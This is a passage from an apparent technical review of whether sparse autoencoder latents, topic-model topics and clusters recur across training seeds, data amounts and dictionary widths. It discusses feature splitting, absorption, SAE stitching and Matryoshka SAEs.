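The unstable latents respond to different things from the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe the latents and kept the descriptions that predicted activations reasonably well. "Substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Typical unstable latents respond to words beginning with "Tor", or to names beginning with "Mc" or "Mac". Typical stable ones respond to "so as to" and other expressions of purpose, or to "no longer" and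 similar negations. Given 100 labelled descriptions, GPT-5 classified 100 new ones as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy, without any other information about the latents.

Perhaps word fragments recur less because there are many nearly equivalent ways to group them. An SAE with room for only some of the possible beginnings of names does about as well with "Tor" as with "Tro", much as k-means does equally well with either split of a square. But 11% of the descriptions of stable latents also mention substrings. Stable latents are so much more numerous that this amounts to about 740 descriptions, compared with about 400 for unstable latents. A description that mentions letters is a reason to check a latent more carefully, but it doesn't show that the latent is unstable.

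### Removing latents to see what they contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues next tested how much the two groups contribute, by switching latents off. The test has four steps:

1. Pick N stable latents at random and, separately, 4N unstable ones.
2. Set the activations of one group to zero and let the decoder rebuild the network's activations from the remaining latents.
3. Measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes.
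4. Put the poorer reconstruction back into GPT-2 in place of the original activations and measure how much worse it predicts the next token.

They repeated this with ten random selections for each N. Step 3 uses *explained variance*, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

EV = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is an activation vector, ĥ its reconstruction and h̄ the average activation vector. A perfect reconstruction has an EV of 1, and an autoencoder that always returns the average has an EV of 0.

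The test switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones because unstable latents are active less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. The unstable set therefore produces about 1.6 times as many activations in total, which somewhat biases the test towards finding that unstable latents matter. Even so, switching them off lowered explained variance only slightly and had a modest effect on GPT-2's predictions, while switching off the smaller stable set did much more damage to both. Switching latents off also shortens the reconstruction, which could itself do harm, so Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test with each reconstruction scaled back to its original length.

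Based on how often latents fire, an average token activates about 38 of the roughly 8,550 stable latents and 3 of the roughly 1,600 unstable ones, with at most 64 latents active in total. The unstable latents are 10% of the dictionary but only about 5% of its activity. The test cannot go beyond N = 400, because it needs 4N unstable latents and there are only about 1,600.

Some latents could matter a great deal in rare cases without much effect on these averages. For example, if a latent is active on one token in 10,000 and determines GPT-2's next word there, switching it off would barely change the average loss. The test also removes latents without replacing them, whereas an SAE trained without the unstable latents would have learned something else in their place. The results therefore support the claim that a typical unstable latent contributes little to the reconstruction, but whether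 a particular one matters would have to be tested directly.

### A network that has learned nothing

Gerasimov and colleagues call their randomly weighted GPT-2 baseline, described earlier, a dead-salmon control. The name apparently refers to a brain-imaging demonstration in which careless statistics produced apparent activity in a dead fish. Few latents recurred reliably in this baseline, but automatic descriptions of its latents could still score highly when a language model used them to predict which passages activate a latent.

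One likely reason is that even a random network turns different words into different activations. A latent can then respond specifically to the word *yellow*, and be accurately described that way, even though the network has learned nothing about yellow.

The test may also have been easy. According to the paper, the language model judged 14 passages per latent: two with the strongest activations, ten from importance sampling (which normally favours strong activations) and two chosen at random. If the first twelve all activate the latent, a model that always answers yes scores at least 0.86. Paulo and Belrose's test had equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so always answering yes would score 0.5. The two sets of scores are therefore not comparable.

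The control cannot show whether a given latent from a trained network reflects something the network learned. For example, a stable latent from the trained GPT-2 could respond to one common word, which is a real regularity in the activations but little evidence of how the network works.

### Are ReLU or TopK SAEs more stable?

The three main studies disagree about which type of SAE gives more repeatable dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose compared several types on GPT-2 and found more overlap between seeds in those trained with an L1 penalty, including the ordinary ReLU type, than in TopK SAEs, even at a similar number of active latents. The two also mention earlier studies in which over 90% of latents recurred between seeds on GPT-2, but those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU.

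Gerasimov and colleagues also worked on GPT-2 and reported explained variance. The other types they tested include *JumpReLU*, which learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets any score below it to zero. All the SAEs in the table have 16,384 latents.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
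| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 4% |

At about 60 active latents per token, ReLU is far more stable than TopK, but it leaves 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction, but the trade-off doesn't explain the whole difference. The second ReLU SAE needs nearly three times as many active latents as the first TopK SAE to explain almost the same variance, but a larger share of its latents are stable. JumpReLU with 93 active latents matches the explained variance of TopK with 80, and it has ten percentage points more stable latents and a third as many unstable ones.

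Song and colleagues found nearly the opposite on two other networks. Their measure, PW-MCC, is the mean cosine similarity under one-to-one matching. Gated SAEs, which also use an L1 penalty, compute whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it is active.

| SAE type | Pythia-160M, 16,384 latents | Gemma 2 2B, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
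| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Dead latents, which Brzozowski and Chung suggest, are the most likely explanation for the ReLU SAEs' mean PW-MCC of 0.47 on Pythia-160M. A latent that never activates gets no training signal from the reconstruction and keeps roughly its random initial direction. Unrelated directions match at only about 0.15 in a dictionary of this size, so each dead latent lowers PW-MCC. If the live ReLU latents agreed as well as the TopK ones, at 0.82, slightly more than half of the dictionary would have to be dead to bring the mean down to 0.47. Song and colleagues report that ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had more dead latents than TopK and Gated ones, and that the rarest ReLU latents pulled down the overall score, but they don't give a count that would show whether half is realistic.

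The GPT-2 results fit this explanation. A dead latent pointing in a random direction would never have a match, so it would count as unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues classed only 0.3% of the latents in their sparser ReLU SAE as unstable, or about 50, so hardly any of that SAE's latents can have been dead in this way. They used an extra loss term that trains latents inactive for more than 20 batches to help reconstruct what the active latents miss, which should keep most latents alive.

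Even without dead latents, the measures could rank SAE types differently. If every latent had a partner with a cosine of 0.65, PW-MCC would be 0.65 and the stable share would be zero. If 60% had partners at 0.95 and the rest had partners at 0.15, PW-MCC would be slightly lower, at 0.63, but the stable share could be as high as 60%.

The choice of settings is another possible cause. Song and colleagues reported each type at the setting where its runs agreed best, without matching the types for explained variance or the number of active latents. On Pythia-160M, the best settings for TopK (k = 20) and ReLU (the strongest penalty) were both at the edge of the range they tried, so other settings might change the gap. Width might matter too, because Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider TopK SAEs, and most of theirs were wider than the ones Song and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M. That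 could explain a low score for TopK in Paulo and Belrose's study, but not why ReLU scored so low in Song and colleagues' study.

Both studies that favour ReLU compared the types on GPT-2, while Song and colleagues used Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, so the disagreement could come from the difference in networks. The network clearly matters for some types, since JumpReLU was close to the bottom on Pythia-160M and second only to TopK on Gemma 2 2B. It would take fairly little compute to calculate PW-MCC for the existing GPT-2 SAEs and to recalculate it for the Pythia SAEs without dead latents. If ReLU then overtook TopK on Pythia-160M, dead latents would be the main cause of the disagreement. Until someone does this, anyone who claims that one type is more stable should name the network and say how they handled dead latents.

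### Reconstruction settles before the dictionary

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much data an SAE needs. They trained four types of SAE on three networks, using a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations from each batch of text (5, 25 or 50 million in total). They compared each SAE with a reference SAE of the same type and settings trained on 500 million activations.

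The SAEs needed little data to reconstruct activations well. Reconstruction was measured as *loss recovered*, which is 1 if the model predicts the next token as well from the reconstruction as from the original activations, and 0 if it predicts as badly as when the activations are set to zero. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that keeps the highest scores across a whole batch instead of for each token. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, loss recovered was higher for the reference by only 0.007 on average at 5 million activations and by 0.002 at 25 million.

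The dictionaries took much longer to agree. The table gives the share of latents that match the reference under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule.

| Network | SAE type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |
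| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% |

Some latents that fail the rule still resemble latents in the reference. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B at 5 million activations, the encoder and decoder matchings already picked the same partner for 67% of latents, and the mean decoder similarity was 0.45. On Qwen3-8B at 50 million, 73% of BatchTopK latents had a partner with similarity above 0.3 on both encoder and decoder vectors, 49% above 0.5 and 18% above 0.7. Many latents seem to be converging on their counterparts in the reference but have not yet reached them. Partners can still have quite different descriptions. In an example from a ReLU SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the small-data latent responded to medical words, while its partner, at a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, responded to mathematical expressions and code.

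The experiment leaves some doubt about whether data or training time made the difference. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps the same for every budget and used each activation only once. With batches of 2,048, 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000, so both statements can be true only if the batch size changed. If the small runs were shorter instead, the smallest would have ended before the 5,000 steps over which the ReLU SAEs gradually introduce their sparsity penalty. The low overlap at 5 million could then be due to unfinished training as much as to a lack of data.

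Another doubt is that the SAEs Ghosh and colleagues compare probably shared a seed, which would likely make their overlap higher than between independent runs. In two of the three example pairs in the paper, the matched latents have the same position number in both SAEs (2782 and 2782, for instance). Latents have no natural order, so this would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. A dead latent that never moved from its starting point in either SAE would even count as a perfect match, which could explain why ReLU SAEs already match so well at 5 million activations.

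Reconstruction error also levelled off before the latents stabilized in the arithmetic network that Liu studied. Song and colleagues found that agreement on Pythia-160M rose throughout training for every SAE type, and was still rising for BatchTopK at the end of a 500-million-token run. Stopping training when reconstruction error levels off may therefore produce an SAE that reconstructs activations well enough but whose individual latents would be quite different after more training.

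Results that depend on the whole dictionary can be reliable even if the latents aren't. Ghosh and colleagues found that the accuracy of recognising a given concept from a single latent changed little with the amount of data. *PhysSAE*, which studies networks that solve differential equations, reports that its measure of how narrowly causal effects are localised was stable across networks trained from different seeds, although the latents did not recur across SAE seeds.

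### More training has a limit

Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about when a smaller sample should lead to the same latents as the full one. If the total amount of data grows without limit and the smaller run always keeps a fixed fraction of it, the two dictionaries converge, provided that four conditions hold:

- Both runs minimise the same loss over the same population of activations.
- The average loss on each sample approaches the average over that population.
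- Training gets closer to the best solution as the data grow.
- All the best solutions contain the same latents, up to their order.

The last condition, *identifiability*, fails for the round cloud in the k-means example no matter how many points one adds. The third condition is also doubtful for SAEs, since training can stop at a local optimum. The theorem separates problems that more data can solve from those it cannot, but it doesn't determine which kind a real SAE has.

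Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their GPT-2 experiment with training lengths from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, using the same TopK settings each time. The share of unstable latents fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%. It was about 10% in the main experiment, which used a billion tokens, so ten times as much training reduced it by only about a fifth. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

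The 8% level applies to one layer of one small network, and all the SAEs at each length received their data in the same order. Rare latents might also need far more than 10 billion tokens, since a latent active once in a million tokens would have only 10,000 training examples. But the curve makes it unlikely that unstable latents are merely undertrained. At a given width and k, some directions an SAE learns seem to depend on its starting weights however long it trains.

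## Changing the number of components

Increasing the number of components in LDA, k-means or an SAE can change every component, because these methods fit all their components together and each one adjusts to the others. In latent semantic analysis, the existing components stay the same and new ones are added after them.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can learn one for each colour and one for each shape, and it then needs two active latents for a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can learn one for every combination and needs only one active latent. Training rewards having few active latents, so the wider SAE learns a latent for "blue square" instead of separate latents for "blue" and "square".

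The usual matching rules can miss this. If the six original directions are at right angles, the "blue square" direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square". At a threshold of 0.7, all nine latents would count as recurring under best match, although the list has changed completely.

A component can stay, split, merge or vanish when the number of components changes. A good way to tell these outcomes apart is to follow the component's items, which are documents for a topic, data points for a cluster and tokens for a latent. The table uses an invented component with 100 items.

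| Outcome | Where its 100 items go in the other list | Best Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | 90 into one component with no other items | 0.90 |
| Splits | 50 and 45 into two components with no other items | 0.50 |
| Merges | 90 into one component with 200 other items | 0.30 |
| Vanishes | 10 into each of ten components with 100 other items | 0.05 |

A Jaccard index threshold of 0.7 would not distinguish among the last three, although a component that has split is much better supported than one that has disappeared.

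### Choosing the number of topics by stability

If the number of components matters this much, researchers need a way to choose it. One idea is to try several numbers and keep the one whose components recur best. Greene, O'Callaghan and Cunningham (2014), in *How Many Topics?*, developed a version of this for topics. They used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates the table of word weights in each document by the product of two smaller tables without negative numbers. One table gives each topic's word weights and the other gives each document's topic weights. For each number of topics k, the procedure has four steps:

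1. Fit k topics to all the documents from a fixed starting point. These are the reference topics.
2. Draw 100 random samples, each with 80% of the documents, and fit k topics to each from a random start.
3. Pair each sample's topics one-to-one with the reference topics and average the similarity of the pairs.
4. Average over the 100 samples to get the stability score for k.

The similarity measure averages the Jaccard index of the two lists' first words, their first two words, their first three and so on. In the paper's example, the lists are *album, music, best, award, win* and *sport, best, win, medal, award*. The five values are 0, 0, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.43, so the average is 0.15. The ordinary Jaccard index for all five words is 0.43, which seems too high for a music topic and a sports topic.

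Greene and colleagues tried k from 2 to 12 on eight collections in which every document already had a category label.

| Collection | Labels | Where stability peaked |
|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 5 | 5 |
| BBC sport | 5 | 4, with a lower peak at 5 |
| The Guardian, 2013 | 6 | 3 and 6 |
| The Irish Times, 2013 | 7 | 2 and 7 |
| The New York Times, 1999 | 4 | a dip at 4 |
| The New York Times, 2003 | 7 | 2, 4 and 7 |
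| Wikipedia, broad labels | 6 | 2 and 4 |
| Wikipedia, narrow labels | 10 | 5 and 10 |

Six of the eight collections have a peak at the number of labels, which is good evidence that the method picks up real structure. Greene and colleagues also ran it on 500 randomly generated documents and found no strong peak. But without the labels, a researcher could not tell which of several peaks to choose, and there may be no single right answer. In the *Guardian* articles, football is its own topic at both k = 3 and k = 6. At k = 3, books, fashion and music merge into one topic about culture, and politics merges with business. Both lists are reasonable descriptions of the newspaper.

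The dip in the 1999 *New York Times* articles has a similar cause. The sports category often, but not always, split into baseball and basketball across the 100 samples. At k = 4 the method could either split sports or separate something else, and small differences between samples could change which it did.

The same approach works for clusters, using shared items instead of shared words. Greene and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one by Brunet and colleagues, which scores how cleanly the consensus matrix divides into groups. The earlier method's scores were above 0.8 for every k and often close to 1, so good and bad values of k differed only slightly. It also missed the peak at six topics in the *Guardian* articles.

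### Why the most stable number is often small

In three of the eight collections, stability was high at k = 2, although the collections had six or seven labels. Greene and colleagues examined the document assignments and found that such solutions usually consist of one small, distinctive topic and one large topic for everything else. The *Irish Times* articles divide into sport and other news, and the Wikipedia pages with broad labels divide into music and everything else. Sports reports share a vocabulary that other articles rarely use, so nearly every sample produces the same split.

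The large topic recurs as reliably as the small one, but only because it contains whatever the small one leaves out. At k = 5, the topics found in the Wikipedia pages with narrow labels had a stability score of 0.87. Four topics covered ice hockey, cricket, the First World War and a mixture of musical genres. The fifth contained all the remaining pages and looked incoherent, yet anyone judging topics by recurrence alone would have accepted it.

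*A Topic Coverage Approach to Evaluation of Topic Models* (2020) reports that, across several kinds of topic model with between 20 and 500 topics, stability tended to fall and coverage (how much of a set of reference topics a model finds) tended to rise as the number of topics increased. Choosing the most stable model would therefore usually mean missing more of the subjects in the texts.

Some measures give better scores to small numbers of components even when the data have no real structure. One such measure renumbers the clusters of two clusterings so that they agree as well as possible, then counts the items with the same label. If both clusterings divide the items at random into equal groups, they agree on slightly more than half of the items with K = 2 clusters, but on only slightly more than a tenth with K = 10. Other measures, such as the proportion of ambiguous clustering, can give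 better scores to large numbers instead, so scores for different values of K are comparable only after correcting for chance at each K.

Topic models can be stable at many different numbers of topics. *Exploring Topic Trends in COVID-19 Research Literature using Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2025) applied Greene and colleagues' method, found consistently high stability even with more than 25 topics, and chose 20. The model with 40 topics also had separate topics for sleep problems, stroke and stem cells, so a reader interested in stroke would have wanted the larger model. Stability can rule out numbers at which the topics change from sample to sample, but the choice among the remaining numbers depends on how much detail the reader needs.

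### Splitting and absorption in SAEs

SAE users face the same choice, but with thousands or even millions of latents. The best-known effect of using more latents is *feature splitting*, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one. Leask and colleagues cite an example from earlier work in which a latent for base64 text (a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters) split into three in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

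Splitting need not do much harm. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Anyone looking for "starts with L" can find both and use them together.

*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a general latent for "starts with the letter L" and a specific one for the token *lion*. One would expect both to be active on *lion*, but the general latent may stay off. The reason is that this saves an active latent. Suppose the network represents *lion* as u + v, where u is a direction shared by all words that start with L, v is specific to *lion*, and both have length 1 and are at right angles. An SAE can reconstruct this in two ways:

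| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder vector of the "starts with L" latent | u | u |
| Decoder vector of the "lion" latent | v | (u + v)/√2 |
| Active on *lion* | both, at 1 each | only "lion", at 1.41 |
| Sum of activations (the L1 penalty) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both solutions reconstruct the input perfectly, but absorption has a lower L1 penalty, and in a TopK SAE it lets another latent be among the K active ones. The "lion" latent now also carries the information that the word starts with L, so the "starts with L" latent doesn't fire on "lion", and its description wouldn't include this exception.

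Chanin and colleagues tested what causes absorption by training a small SAE with four latents on artificial data that contained four directions in 50 dimensions. The SAE recovered all four directions when they were active independently. Absorption occurred when one direction appeared only together with another, as *lion* appears only together with "starts with L".

Chanin and colleagues then found it in Gemma 2 2B. One latent was active on most tokens that start with S, but not on *short*, which had its own latent. The "short" latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that a simple classifier used to recognise an initial S, about a fifth of the general latent's similarity. But on *short* it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off greatly reduced the network's ability to name the first letter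 of *short*. Switching it off had little effect once they had removed the "starts with S" direction from its decoder vector, which is strong evidence that the latent for one word had taken over information about spelling.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs, so it directly affects comparisons across widths. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) studied a small network trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for words about girls and women, such as *she*, *girl* and the names *Lily* and *Sue*. The closest latent in an SAE with 1,000 latents did not respond to *Lily*, which had its own latent. Someone comparing decoder vectors could well conclude that the general latent stayed, although it now misses a name that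 is common in these stories.

Absorption could also make latents fail to match across seeds. In the example above, the "starts with L" latent needs an encoder vector that gives a positive score for other L-words and zero for *lion*, and u − v does this. If a second run absorbs *lemon* instead, its encoder vector is u − w, where w is the direction specific to *lemon*. The two decoder vectors are identical, but the encoder vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so the latent would fail Paulo and Belrose's test. Real latents are less tidy than this example, and Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption explains most of their results. They found no sign of it in their SAEs, but say the available test may not work well for the part of the network they studied.

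### Moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one

When a wider SAE has a latent without an obvious counterpart in a narrower one, the latent may represent something new or only represent differently something the narrower SAE already covers. Leask and colleagues developed *SAE stitching* to tell these cases apart. They used eight SAEs trained on GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and two from the Gemma Scope collection.

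The idea is to add one latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one and measure the reconstruction error again. If the error falls, the latent contributed information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues use decoder similarity as a shortcut:

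1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller one.
2. Call the latent *novel* if this is below a threshold, and a *reconstruction latent* otherwise.
3. Add the novel latents to the smaller SAE one at a time.
4. Link the remaining latents of the two SAEs wherever their similarity is above the threshold. This produces small groups of related latents.
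5. For each group, remove the smaller SAE's latents and insert the larger SAE's latents in their place.

By the end, the smaller SAE has become the larger one. Step 3 increases the number of active latents per token, and step 5 usually reduces it, because the larger SAE represents the same information with fewer active latents.

The threshold came from the single-latent tests. For GPT-2, adding a latent to the smaller SAE tended to reduce the reconstruction error if the latent's best match was below 0.7. For Gemma 2 2B, the boundary was 0.4. A Gemma latent with a best match of 0.5 would count as missing under the usual 0.7 rule, although adding it would probably make the reconstruction worse. A low match score does not by itself show that a latent contains new information.

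Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents and found that 657 latents in the larger SAE, or 43%, were novel. The other 879 re-expressed information the smaller SAE already captured. One novel latent responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On tokens where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. The pattern was similar when averaged over all 657 novel latents.

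Swapping in latents that re-express what the smaller SAE already captures seems to matter about as much as adding novel ones. Adding all the novel latents reduced the error by almost 10%. The complete larger SAE has an error of 2.22, 18% below the smaller SAE's 2.72, so nearly half of the improvement must have come from the swaps.

Some of the 43% may come from randomness in training. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same width, 94% of the latents had a match above 0.7, so about 6% would look novel without any change in width. This correction is small, but wide TopK SAEs often agree much less across seeds, so a comparison between two widths could mostly measure the effect of the seed. Comparisons of widths should therefore include a second SAE at each width, trained with a different seed.

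The share of novel latents also varies from one doubling to another. Bussmann and colleagues, describing the same work, give it as one third, a figure that may refer to other pairs of widths.

### Breaking latents into parts

Some reconstruction latents closely matched several latents in the smaller SAE, as "blue square" matches both "blue" and "square". To see whether this was common, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they called a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 decoder vectors of one GPT-2 SAE. It learned to reconstruct each vector from about four of its 2,304 *meta-latents*.

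A latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system split into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The Californian cities may appear because Google, which makes Android, is based in California.

Leask and colleagues also gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' decoder vectors with their closest counterparts from an ordinary SAE of similar width and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE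 performed only slightly worse. Many latents in wide SAEs therefore seem to be combinations of latents that narrower SAEs find.

The decomposition is far from complete, though, since the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance of the decoder vectors. The structure it finds is real, because four directions chosen from 2,304 random ones would explain only about 5% of an unrelated vector in 768 dimensions. But the Einstein latent may contain information specific to Einstein that none of its parts has. GPT-2 might also use "Einstein" as a single unit in later layers, which a meta-SAE can't detect because it is trained only on the decoder vectors.

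Leask and colleagues tested whether a large enough SAE would find *canonical* units, a single complete list of features that cannot be divided further. They conclude that no single width provides such a list, because narrow SAEs miss information and wide SAEs contain many compounds. They recommend choosing the width that works best for the task, and acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. Given their findings, a latent that disappears at another width may still be represented there, either within a compound or as separate parts.

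### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues tried to get a single SAE to learn general and specific latents together. Their *Matryoshka SAE*, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several SAEs of increasing size. The smallest uses only the first m₁ latents, the next uses the first m₂, and so on up to the full width. All of them have to reconstruct the activations, so the loss is a sum over the sizes m:

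loss = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. A small extra term keeps latents from dying.

In the *lion* example, suppose the smallest SAE contains the "starts with L" latent but not the "lion" latent. Its squared error on *lion* is 1 if the general latent is active and 2 if it is not. Keeping the general latent off now increases the training loss, and the "lion" latent, which comes later in the list, can be limited to what is specific to *lion*.

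On artificial data with a known hierarchy, the ordinary SAE's general latents switched off whenever a more specific one was active, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the true directions with little overlap between them. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues report that the Matryoshka SAE had much less absorption but slightly worse reconstruction.

In a Matryoshka SAE, as in latent semantic analysis, a longer list of components begins with the shorter one, so switching from the first 1,000 latents to the first 3,000 keeps all the original ones. This overlap is built into the design, so it isn't evidence that the latents would recur in a new run. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents return across training runs or sparsity levels.

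### Three widths in a network for molecules

Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, trained a small network to generate drug-like molecules written as strings of characters. For each of its six layers, they trained SAEs with 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 latents, then found the best match in the larger SAE for each latent of the smaller one. *Recovery* is the share of the smaller SAE's latents whose best match scores above 0.9. The table gives the mean best-match score, followed by recovery.

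| Layer | 2,048 to 4,096 | 4,096 to 8,192 | 2,048 to 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62, 46% | 0.41, 23% | 0.63, 47% |
| 1 | 0.94, 79% | 0.94, 82% | 0.92, 72% |
| 2 | 0.92, 68% | 0.93, 74% | 0.88, 49% |
| 3 | 0.90, 58% | 0.91, 65% | 0.86, 38% |
| 4 | 0.86, 45% | 0.90, 61% | 0.82, 27% |
| 5 | 0.79, 35% | 0.86, 53% | 0.77, 27% |

Varadi and colleagues report a mean best match of about 0.90 and recovery of 55–65% for layers 3 to 5. This summary fits the doublings in layer 3 and the step from 4,096 to 8,192 in layer 4 fairly well, but it is too favourable for the other steps in layers 4 and 5, where recovery falls as low as 27%. All the mean best matches are far above the 0.15 to 0.17 that random directions would give.

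The two figures differ because many latents return slightly changed. In layer 3, for instance, the mean is 0.90, but 42% of the latents have matches no higher than 0.9. Varadi and colleagues suggest that some of these may have split into narrower latents, but they did not check. From layer 1 onwards, quadrupling the width loses more latents than either doubling, as expected if changes accumulate. Layer 0 is an exception and also has the poorest recovery in the table, so stability doesn't simply decline with depth.

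These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Leask and colleagues, who started from the larger SAE and measured how many of its latents were new. Varadi and colleagues measured how many of the smaller SAE's latents recurred in the larger one. If every latent of a narrow SAE recurred in one twice as wide, recovery would be 100%, but half of the wider dictionary could still be new. Varadi and colleagues also didn't compare SAEs of equal width, so the effect of width can't be separated from that of retraining in their figures.

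### Larger networks and other networks

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on smaller language models tended to share more latents between seeds, with much more overlap for Pythia-160M than for Llama 3 8B. But they gave larger networks wider SAEs and used different training texts. Greater width also reduced the overlap within a single network, so width alone could explain some or all of the difference. Training SAEs of several widths on both networks would help separate the effects of network size and SAE width.

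Decoder similarity can be a poor guide to whether two different networks share latents. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a LessWrong post by an independent researcher, covers nine copies of Pythia-70M with the same architecture but different training seeds. SAEs from different copies had a mean best-match decoder similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. But when the researcher applied one copy's SAE to another copy's activations, its average explained variance was negative from the second block onwards, which is worse than always predicting the mean activation.

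The researcher then looked for a rotation to align one copy's activations with the other's. After this single rotation, the same SAE reached an explained variance of 0.85 to 0.99. *Features of SAEs are universal* presents this as evidence that the networks learn the same features in differently oriented spaces.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with the high decoder similarity. The rotations looked random, and a random rotation in Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions would leave the two sets of decoder vectors almost unrelated. With 16,384 latents, the typical best match would have a similarity of about 0.2. The similarity may be high because the SAEs started from the same weights and changed little during training, in which case it would not reflect what the networks had learned.

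The success after rotation is also weaker evidence than it looks. In a baseline test, the SAE reconstructed random noise with the same mean and correlations as the real activations, with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. It therefore does well on almost any data that shares those statistics. The rotation shows that the two networks' activations have a similar overall shape, but not that individual latents correspond. Testing that would require matching the latents one by one after the rotation and checking whether the pairs are active on the same tokens in new text.

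Decoder vectors from networks of different sizes can't be compared directly because they have different numbers of coordinates. GPT-2's vectors have 768 and Llama 3 8B's have 4,096. Researchers can instead give both networks the same text and match latents that are active on the same words. Some evidence from a single network supports this approach. For pairs of GPT-2 latents with a decoder similarity above 0.5, Leask and colleagues found that decoder similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in how similar their activations were.

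Matching by activity also has a weakness, because latents that respond to a single word can appear even in networks with random weights. A convincing comparison between a small and a large network would therefore need the random-weights baseline at both sizes.

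## Finding out why a component did not return

A component can fail to return for several reasons, and each calls for a different response. More data may bring back a rare concept, but it won't help if several different sets of components fit the data equally well. Most of the direct evidence on causes comes from SAEs, because researchers can build artificial activations from directions they chose and then check what an SAE recovers. Topic models and clusterings can fail for the same reasons.

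The first thing to check is how far the best match fell below the threshold. A latent whose best match has a cosine of 0.68 narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.7, and another run may well contain a match. With 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, a best match of 0.2 is barely above the chance level of 0.15, so the other run has no latent like it.

### When sparsity leaves only one solution

With more latents than dimensions, infinitely many weighted sums of decoder vectors can give the same activation vector, so a unique answer has to come from the limit on how many latents are active. The *spark condition* defines when that limit is strict enough. Let A be the matrix whose columns are the decoder vectors. A *code* is the list of activations for one input, and it is k-sparse if at most k of its entries differ from zero. The dictionary A satisfies the condition if, for any two k-sparse codes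 f and f′,

A f = A f′ implies f = f′

The *spark* of a matrix A is the size of the smallest group of columns in which one column is a linear combination of the others. Different k-sparse codes always produce different reconstructions if and only if the spark is greater than 2k.

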